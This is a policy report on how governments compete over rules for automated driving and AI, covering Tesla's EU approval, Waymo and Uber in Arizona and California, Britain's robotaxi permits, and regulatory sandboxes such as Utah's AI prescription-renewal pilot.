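The early followers relied heavily on the driver's legal responsibility. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official was worried about speeding but said the country approved FSD because drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. This explains who pays the fine, but it does not protect pedestrians from speeding cars. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026).

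Tesla also lobbied these authorities directly. In April it shared a safety "dashboard" with regulators across the EU. The dashboard compared cars that Tesla's engineering drivers drove using FSD with ordinary owners' cars. The FSD sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, honking and failing to indicate. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters all said the study gave no evidence for Tesla's central claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

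Finland took longer and asked harder questions. Traficom examined how the system handles slippery roads and whether it can overtake safely on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view. It also asked how the review had allowed for worn cars, since Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular inspections. Traficom saw little urgency because only about 6,500 cars in the country, or 0.24% of the fleet, were eligible. It still took an overall positive view in June, and Finland recognised the approval later in the year.

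Speed was the main objection elsewhere. Drivers could set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The feature was meant to help when the car misread a sign or other traffic was going faster, but Traficom noted that it also made deliberate speeding possible. A Swedish transport authority recommended in a letter of 30 April that Sweden vote no unless Tesla disabled the feature, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. A second Swedish regulator had not yet decided the country's position. Northern regulators also worried about icy roads and about drivers bypassing the safeguards against phone use, according to emails quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

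France at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced in September that it would run its own tests. Germany did not recognise the Dutch approval either. Its transport ministry thought the name Full Self-Driving was misleading, and the minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability.

### What Tesla changed

*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla and the German ministry agreed in the September talks that the car could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. Tesla also offered the new name. The RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers.

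These changes apply across Europe, including in countries that had accepted the 50% margin without amendment. By contrast, when one national medicines agency objected to a drug, the firm could withdraw its application there and sell the same drug everywhere else.

But the new margin is a percentage of the limit that the car detects. If the car reads a 30 km/h sign as 50, the cap allows 55 km/h. Johanna.be, a Belgian road safety group, recorded speeds up to 50% above the legal limit, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Reports of Belgian tests had appeared by late September, before the RDW approved the change, so they probably describe the old version. The new version may still misread signs.

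The compromise also falls short of what the Swedish authority and ETSC wanted. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argued that both of the system's speed-related functions are illegal under existing rules, not just too generous, and called on governments to reject them.

### The postponed vote

Traficom had expected the committee to vote in October. The committee discussed the file at two meetings without voting, and the next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that nobody gave a reason for the changes and that the draft agenda for 15 December is the first to mention a possible formal vote. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before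 it can receive EU-wide approval.

As of 5 December the vote had not taken place. The day before, the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France would vote yes. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) adds that his ministry had asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and attend promptly to drivers' feedback.

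The population requirement is harder for Tesla to meet than the three more votes Prior says it needs. The twelve states that allow the system contain only about 29% of the EU's population. Adding France and Germany would bring the total to 14 states and about 62%, so Tesla would still need a state such as Spain or Poland. A state that recognises the approval may not vote yes. Estonia recognised it in spring but was still undecided about the vote in June. Bilger has said that Germany would look at what it could do alone if EU approval fails.

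### Copying, checking and competing

The early recognitions look mostly like copying. Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research, and Estonia's and Denmark's official reasons concern the driver's liability more than the system's performance. Relying on another country's review is reasonable for a small authority if that review was sound, but these regulators had limited means of judging whether it was. They could read the Dutch file and question the RDW, but outside experts who might have found weaknesses in the review could not see the test results.

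I found little evidence that the states that followed the Netherlands were competing. A state that recognises another's approval earns no review fee, and no government said it did so to attract Tesla. Germany had the strongest economic motive to please the company, which has a factory near Berlin, but it was among the states that waited. The RDW's position is more ambiguous. It depended on Tesla's cooperation and billed the company for the work, but the reported emails contain no mention of a rival authority that might have taken the application. Tesla's pressure could have had the same effect on a regulator with no rivals.

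Finland and France checked the system themselves, and Germany negotiated changes to it. This scrutiny raised the standard, since the RDW had approved a 50% margin that Tesla later gave up. It succeeded largely because Tesla needed votes. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so without them Tesla would have needed nearly every other state to vote yes. A small country acting alone would have had much less influence, and Tesla had little reason to offer any country a different product until the vote drew near.

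The effect on safety is still unknown. Countries approved the system at different times, which allows a comparison, because the same car models had it in the Netherlands from April but not in France. Deaths will be too rare to compare for some time, but injuries and insurance claims per kilometre might show a large difference sooner. The RDW could help by publishing the monthly data it collects from Tesla, separating kilometres driven with the system on from those driven with it off.

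## Driverless taxis in Arizona, California and Britain

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, so allowing one on the road is a bigger risk than the Dutch took with Tesla. In the United States, the states make that decision. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, but it had none for automated driving when the states began writing their own rules. California required a good deal from companies, while Arizona required almost nothing, and Arizona's governor said openly that he was competing with California.

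### Uber leaves San Francisco

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents for the federal government, compared California's and Arizona's rules in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). California adopted its first rules on testing in September 2014. Companies needed a permit and had to train their test drivers, report crashes, and tell the state once a year how often the software had switched off or a driver had taken over. In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order that allowed testing with or without anyone in the car, provided someone directed its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply to the state's transport department.

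In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the permit rules didn't cover its cars because each had a safety driver (Fortune, 2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Less than a day after taking its cars off the city's streets, Uber was trucking them to Arizona (KQED, *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, complained of California's bureaucracy and said, "California may not want you, but we do" (SFBay, 2016). He also said that companies were "fleeing California" and unveiled a welcome banner near the State Capitol (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Uber decision could have big impact on Arizona*).

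No British minister has been this explicit about a rival's rules. But Ducey was advertising an order that was already sixteen months old, not changing a rule to win Uber over, and the difference between the two states' rules mattered less to companies than he implied. The Drive reports that California would let Uber continue if it took out the same permit as twenty other companies, and that Uber said it had no plans to. Uber changed its mind and got a California permit in March 2017. By going to Arizona, it had gained a few months and avoided a state review of its testing.

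### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system to leave hard braking to the operator when it could only soften a crash.

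The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had made the same trip 73 times without trouble, and on this one she looked at the phone for about a third of the time.

The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and blamed many of the other failings on Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software drove, without fully replacing them. When Uber later simulated the crash, a newer version of the software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

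Strictly, the car was not autonomous, because a human was supposed to check everything it did. That check failed because people stop scrutinising a system that is usually right, a problem that Britain's AI Airlock later described in hospitals. Arizona had not asked how the company kept its safety driver alert, which any regulator that relies on such a driver needs to know.

The NTSB listed the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it before issuing a permit. Reviewers might have questioned the one-person crew. It is much less certain that California's permit would have prevented the death. Uber had trained its operator and banned phone use,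 and a company can meet training and monitoring requirements on paper while supervising badly. The NTSB also cautioned that nobody had comprehensively studied whether stricter state rules made testing safer. Critics thought that California's annual count of disengagements might encourage companies to keep the software driving when it should hand over to the operator.

Nearly all the harm from a test car in Tempe falls on people in Arizona, so the worked example at the start would predict strict rules there. Ducey may have chosen lax ones anyway because the benefit was visible at once, while a fatal crash was unlikely in any given month and easy to ignore. He suspended Uber's testing only eight days after a fatal crash happened.

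### What the states did next

Arizona punished Uber but kept its own rules. Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed a second order, covering cars with nobody inside. It required their developers to send the transport department a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and met registration and insurance requirements. The department had no process for checking these statements, and companies with a person in the car did not have to send one. In October 2018 a third order set up an institute to research automated driving and advise on policy. The NTSB found that, as of November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Arizona put its approach into statute in 2021 and still relied on companies' own statements.

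Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded more to the crash than Arizona did. Its transport department published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced them. The department asked companies to explain how they dealt with tired or inattentive operators, and to use either two people or specially trained operators above 25 miles per hour. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the department said they valued the permit as a sign of the state's approval.

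METRO Magazine reported that Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and planned limited testing in Pittsburgh and two Californian cities. Uber had moved to Arizona to avoid a permit, then chose to test in two states with more oversight. However, Arizona had suspended its testing, which left Uber little reason to stay.

California's rules for driverless cars took effect on 2 April 2018, two weeks after the Tempe crash. They followed years of preparation, so the date doesn't show that California was reacting to the crash.

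### Whether strict permits kept companies out of California

The DMV had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver by January 2019, so the requirement evidently did not deter most developers. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 36 companies with such a permit and six that have received one for testing without a driver. The number may have fallen since 2019 as much because of failures and mergers in the industry as because of the rules. In the year to November 2025, permit holders' vehicles covered more than nine million test miles in the state, nearly half of them without a driver.

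Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates the American market. Its cars had driven the following distances with no human driver by June 2026, according to Waymo:

| Area | State | Million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Arizona | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | California | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | California | 67.1 |
| Austin | Texas | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | Georgia | 8.6 |

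California now accounts for about 55% of the total, but Arizona, with its looser rules, had a driverless service earlier. Waymo first offered its service in Phoenix, where it opened to the public in October 2020, according to CBS News. California could not have had a paid service by then. Companies there need permission from the DMV, which authorises the cars, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether they may carry passengers for money. The CPUC did not set its criteria for charging fares until November 2020 (CPUC, 2026). California's advantages are its large, rich cities and the companies' engineers, who already live there.

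Waymo's rivals also started in more permissive places. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas required no permit, but used human drivers in the Bay Area because California had not authorised it to operate without them. Zoox, a Californian company owned by Amazon, opened its service to the public in Las Vegas that September. Companies seem to choose where to start partly by the rules. But Texas, whose loose rules had attracted companies, passed a law in the month of Tesla's launch that requires state authorisation for driverless vehicles.

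California did lose business in heavy goods vehicles. Until April 2026 it banned automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), and Carrier Atlas, a trade site, reports that many Californian companies had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas. The California DMV announced the end of the ban in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and referred to "opening the California market". Trucking Dive described the change as part of a national movement of states allowing driverless freight. If California has ever responded to its rivals, it was probably in lifting this ban, although the DMV did not mention Texas as a reason.

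California did not copy Texas's rules. A truck developer must drive 500,000 miles with a human on board before testing without one, and another 500,000 without a driver before starting a commercial service. Only 100,000 miles at each stage have to be in California, so a company that left for Texas can meet most of the requirement with miles driven there. The requirement for cars and vans is 50,000 miles with a driver. The DMV previously required no fixed mileage to move between permits, so California now has a form of staged authorisation.

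The same rules placed new burdens on Waymo and other companies already running services. They must now report every crash to the state, as well as every time a car gets stuck in traffic and a human has to move it. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. Since July 2026 companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, on a dedicated line that a 2024 state law requires.

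### The freeway ban of November 2026

Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and according to the California Assembly it had acted against only two companies. One was Cruise, owned by General Motors. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV had no penalty milder than stopping the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its permission to run cars without a driver after claims that it had misled the DMV by pausing its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained that permission, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

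The new rules let the DMV restrict the number of cars, the hours, the area or the type of road. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways in California. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that its cars hit nothing on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt there.

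The DMV's main complaint was that the problem kept recurring. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an earlier pause in May. Waymo then reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones to federal authorities and resumed service. To resume again, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar hazards. The DMV has given no date for its return.

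Waymo then stopped all its US freeway rides, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has authority only in California, but its decision also led to passengers in Arizona, Florida and Texas losing the service. This resembles the California effect in car emissions, although nobody forced Waymo to adopt one standard, and its software could easily treat Phoenix differently. But a construction zone looks much the same in Phoenix, and Waymo would have found it hard to explain a crash there caused by a fault that a regulator had just identified. A strict state can therefore protect people in lax ones when it finds a defect that the product has everywhere.

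### How safe the cars are

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Up to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and Potter gives the same percentage for all crashes causing injury.

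Other research also generally finds fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises two studies led by Kusano. The first, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. The second, covering 56.7 million, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. A separate study of insurance claims, which adjusted for where people lived, also found a substantial reduction. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in Waymo, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than human drivers', but it had only recently started there, so that figure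 is probably based on few miles.

There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on city streets, but the evidence is weaker on several matters that regulators have to decide. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as figures for surface streets, so the comparison is of little use for judging safety on freeways, where California intervened. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' point that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's total mileage would produce about three deaths, too few for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. The injury figures also leave out incidents in which a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone or blocks a fire engine.

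Federal investigators are still examining individual cases. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and both the NTSB and NHTSA opened inquiries.

None of this settles whether California's permits made the cars safer than they would have been under Arizona's rules. Waymo runs much the same software in both states. Since 2021 companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California and 435 in Arizona, but the totals are hard to compare because California has several developers' test cars as well as Waymo's taxis, and San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on than the suburbs of Phoenix. The permits may matter more for weaker companies than for Waymo. Cruise lost its permission in California after a serious crash and an incomplete account of it, and Arizona's system of written statements had no obvious way to discover that such an account was incomplete.

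### Britain's unused permit

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act requires ministers to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward pilots of taxi and bus services to spring 2026, saying they would bring jobs and investment. Uber immediately said it would run a pilot in London with Wayve, a British developer.

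The route opened on time on 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the Act came into force together with regulations for "Automated Passenger Services" permits (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, which allows trials with or without a safety driver. A taxi-like service also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

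On 3 September Uber and Wayve carried their first paying passengers under older law. Transport for London had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. Wayve called it the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. As with Tesla's system in the Netherlands, the car drives and a person supervises, but the supervisor is a professional driver. When the service launched, no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

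Britain's fast route may be unused for several reasons. The technology may not be ready. Waymo needed years of mapping and testing before it took drivers out of its cars, and London's streets are narrow and irregular. The permit may be demanding, in which case Britain has opened a route early without lowering the standard for using it. Or the companies may need more time, since the scheme had been open for less than four months. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press that the process of getting approval to remove the driver was "still playing out" and that it was unclear how long it would take (*Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026).

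All three explanations weigh against the fear that an early date means a lax approval. If the permit were a formality, a company that wanted the publicity of running Britain's first driverless taxi would have hurried to get one. The episode also shows that a government can compete to have an early law without rushing to approve any service. An early law may still bring benefits, because Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu are also preparing commercial services in London. Ministers will be more tempted to loosen the approval process later, if the British pilots produce no driverless cars and another country's do. A change to the conditions of the first stage before anyone has passed it would be a clear warning sign.

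### Other countries

Several other governments legislated before Britain, and some have had driverless services for years.

| Country | Date | What became possible |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 2021 | Driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a person supervising remotely |
| China | August 2022 | Baidu may charge for rides with no human in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing |
| Japan | April 2023 | Driverless services with a permit from the regional authorities |
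| United Arab Emirates | November 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, run by the Chinese company WeRide with Uber |

Germany's government said in 2021 that it wanted Germany to be the first country to bring driverless vehicles from research into everyday use. Germany was first with a national law, but the companies with the most advanced software were American and Chinese and began at home. In September 2026 the Associated Press still contrasted Europe's caution with the United States and China, where robotaxis run without drivers in several cities. The Gulf is a better example of a place that attracted foreign companies, since Abu Dhabi had no large developer of its own. Its rules were only part of the attraction, because it also offered a rich city, wide modern roads and a government eager to host the companies.

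### A common rule for automated driving

Vehicle regulators already have a forum for agreeing on standards, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Members of its 1958 agreement, including the EU, Britain and Japan, accept one another's approvals of vehicle parts and systems that meet the agreed UN rules. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, is not a member of that agreement. It and China belong to a parallel 1998 agreement that sets common technical rules without requiring members to accept foreign approvals.

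The forum's first rule for cars that drive themselves, Regulation 157, took effect in January 2021. It covered motorway traffic up to 60 km/h, a limit later raised to 130 km/h, and the driver still has to take over when the car signals. A working group finished a much broader draft for automated driving systems in January 2026, and the forum planned to vote on it in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a documented argument that its system is safe, let an authority audit how it manages safety, and keep reporting once the vehicles are in use. The NTSB found these things missing in Arizona. The draft has a separate version for each agreement.

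Since 2022, the EU has had its own rules for approving fully driverless vehicles, which limit each manufacturer to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission promised to loosen that limit gradually and to open large cross-border test areas from 2026. Under type approval, one national authority's decision can apply across the whole bloc, as Tesla's case shows.

A common rule would make it harder for a country to attract developers with a weaker technical standard. But if countries recognised each other's approvals, a country that approved a vehicle carelessly would suffer a smaller share of the resulting harm. Both effects apply only to approval of the vehicle. Each city or country would still decide whether a service may carry passengers on its streets, and the people put at risk by that decision live under the government that made it.

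## Regulatory sandboxes from British finance to AI

Arizona let any company test self-driving cars without a permit. A regulatory sandbox is a narrower concession, granted to one company at a time for a fixed period under a regulator's supervision. More than fifty countries have set one up for financial firms, and every EU member state must provide one for AI. Governments may be racing to attract start-ups, or regulators may simply be copying a useful policy. Which explanation is right depends largely on whether firms in the sandbox still have to obey the ordinary rules.

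### How a sandbox runs

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of drugs. Small firms with new financial products struggled to tell which of the existing rules applied to them, and a trial on a few customers would let them and the regulator find out. Most later schemes follow roughly the same steps:

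1. The firm applies, explaining how its product would help customers and why it needs the sandbox. The FCA also asks whether the idea is new and ready to test. In its first two rounds it received 146 applications and accepted 50.
2. The firm and the regulator agree on a test plan. The plan limits the number of customers and the length of the test, and sets out how the firm will protect or compensate people if something goes wrong.
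3. The firm runs the test and reports the results. The regulator can change the terms or stop the test.
4. The firm leaves. It may seek full permission, change the product or give up. The regulator may rewrite its guidance or propose a change to the rule.

Some sandboxes only offer tests and advice. The firm must obey all existing rules, but it learns early how the regulator will apply them. Britain's AI Airlock for medical devices works this way. Other sandboxes suspend a rule that would otherwise forbid the product, as Utah's AI sandbox does. The FCA does some of both. It gives unlicensed firms a restricted licence for the test and can waive some of its own rules, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament.

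Whether a sandbox offers advice or waivers matters for a race between regulators. Advice can speed up approval without changing the standard, but a waiver changes the standard for the people in the test and, if the test goes well, perhaps later for everyone.

### Copies of the British scheme

Other financial regulators copied the FCA quickly. Many governments wanted to host fintechs, technology firms that offer financial services. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* reported that around 50 countries had followed Britain, citing a 2020 survey. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted sandboxes in 57 countries by August 2022. Ahern lists 19 EU member states, about 70% of the total, with a financial sandbox in 2024.

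That speed could come from a race or from simple imitation, as with the spread of company law among American states. A sandbox is easy to announce, and regulators everywhere faced the same confusing new products. Ahern suggests that the countries that stayed out may have lacked technical expertise, staff or money. She also sees a tension between the regulators' old job of limiting risk and their new one of encouraging innovation.

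### What the studies measured

The best evidence is on fundraising. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms entering the British sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, and they were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. A plausible explanation is that investors find it hard to judge a young firm whose product may turn out to be illegal, and a regulator's scrutiny removes some of that doubt.

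The obvious difficulty is that the FCA selected firms with promising products that were ready to test, and such firms might have attracted investors anyway. Because the FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, Cornelli and colleagues could compare the change in funding at a firm that had just entered the sandbox with the change over the same period at firms that were not in it. This controls for constant differences between firms, such as better founders, and for changes in the investment market that affect all firms.

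It doesn't fully remove the problem of timing, because firms decide when to apply. A firm may apply just as its product becomes good enough to interest investors, and its funding would then rise even if the sandbox had done nothing. The result is good evidence that entering the sandbox goes with better funding, and reasonable evidence that the sandbox causes some of the improvement.

Hellmann and colleagues found positive spillovers, so the British sandbox probably did not just move funding to the chosen firms from rivals outside it. But Ahern notes that sandboxes use a lot of staff time to help a few firms, and that policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition.

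Neither British study measured harm to customers, for example through complaints or lost savings. A test with a few hundred customers would rarely reveal an uncommon harm, and nobody has a matching group of customers who bought the same product without a sandbox. The studies also did not follow firms across borders. Ahern cites research that found more venture investment in fintech after a sandbox opened, but investment in other countries need not have fallen, because investors may have been backing firms that would otherwise not have existed.

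A sandbox can therefore help firms, which gives a government a reason to open one. Little research has measured whether sandboxes draw firms from elsewhere or endanger customers, even in finance, which has used them the longest.

### The EU's compulsory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Before selling one, a developer must show that it meets requirements on accuracy and human oversight, among other things, and then affix the CE mark. Each member state must provide at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others, where developers can prepare to meet these requirements. The Act originally required the sandboxes by 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the deadline into 2027, one of several delays to the Act.

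Ahern warns that 27 sets of national officials may interpret the Act differently and that developers may then engage in "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country with the most convenient interpretation. A firm would benefit because, when it leaves the sandbox, the national authority writes a report on what it did and learned, and the Act requires regulators and notified bodies elsewhere to take that report positively into account. A firm that keeps to its test plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith also cannot be fined under the Act.

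A country that gave lax advice would bear little of the resulting harm, because the developer could sell the finished system throughout the EU. Unlike the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, a sandbox report does not need a vote by other governments before it can influence regulators in other countries.

But Ahern also fears that firms won't use the sandboxes at all. Officials generally can't relax legal requirements inside a sandbox. A good report from the sandbox doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies, whereas following the EU's official technical standards does. Firms may also worry about showing confidential designs to a regulator that will later police them. These drawbacks weaken the arbitrage argument, because a firm has little reason to search Europe for the most lenient sandbox if even that one generally can't relax the law.

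Spain is the best early test. Its government set up a pilot by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and chose twelve high-risk systems for it in April 2025. The firms prepared to meet requirements that did not yet bind them, so joining the pilot was hardly a way to escape regulation. The decree required applicants to be resident or established in Spain, or to join a group led by one that was, so a foreign developer without a base in Spain could not apply alone. Spain's AI supervisor later published guides based on the pilot, so other countries could see how it interpreted the Act and object.

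Denmark opened a sandbox in 2024 that began with advice on data protection law, which again offered firms clarity rather than leniency. Ahern thinks countries moved early partly to become attractive places to launch an AI business, so there is some competition, though so far they seem to be competing to explain the rules first.

The Act also limits how much national schemes can differ. The European Commission must write common rules on who may enter a sandbox, how authorities select participants and how participants leave, and it consulted on a draft in December 2025. National authorities must coordinate through a board of all member states and report on their sandboxes each year. These rules mostly concern procedure, so they would not stop an official in one country from accepting weaker human oversight than an official in another, and annual reports might reveal the difference only after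 the product was on sale. Ahern's request for guidance on the Act's substance is therefore sensible, even though the arbitrage she fears has yet to appear.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah's sandbox is a better test of competition on standards, because it suspends rules. The state's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The Office can relax a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, with extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. Before signing, the Office tries out the product and looks for ways to make it fail, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

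The American company Doctronic, which has run a health chatbot since 2023, proposed that its software renew prescriptions already written by a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

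To renew a prescription through the software, a patient must live in Utah, prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise, a doctor decides. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, the legal category for drugs with a risk of abuse.

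Utah agreed not to enforce its ban on practising without a licence against this use of the software. A doctor's name still goes on each prescription, but the state also agreed not to discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct merely for letting their names be used on renewals decided by the software. This is in tension with the Office's assurance to patients, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy and federal law still apply. The state can end the agreement at any time.

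Human checking decreases in three stages. Utah has since approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose software issues initial prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

| What doctors check | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Prescriptions afterwards | All those for the next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
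| A sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

This is staged authorisation. Doctronic becomes autonomous AI in the second stage, when its decisions reach the pharmacy before a doctor sees them.

The Office later made the first stage harder. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move on, and the Office must approve each move. This is an improvement, since experience with allergy pills reveals little about blood thinners. But 250 is still a small number. Even if none of 250 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. The original agreement also listed what Doctronic should measure but didn't set the scores it had to reach.

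The early evidence for Doctronic was thinner than the trial evidence for IDx-DR, the eye-screening software. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations, which the company's two founders co-wrote. The software's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study did not test prescription renewals. Utah was in effect collecting that missing evidence during the first stage, while doctors still checked every prescription.

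### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

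The 97% figure is the less informative one, because it counts a case as agreement if either of two doctors agreed with the software. The second doctor agreed with the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases. Doctors also disagree with one another, though, and the state's AI office told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. All these reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

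The choice of figure could matter for the next stage. In pilots like Nolla's, the Office lets the software act alone only after doctors agree with at least 95% of its decisions. Doctronic would pass that test on the second figure but fail it on the first.

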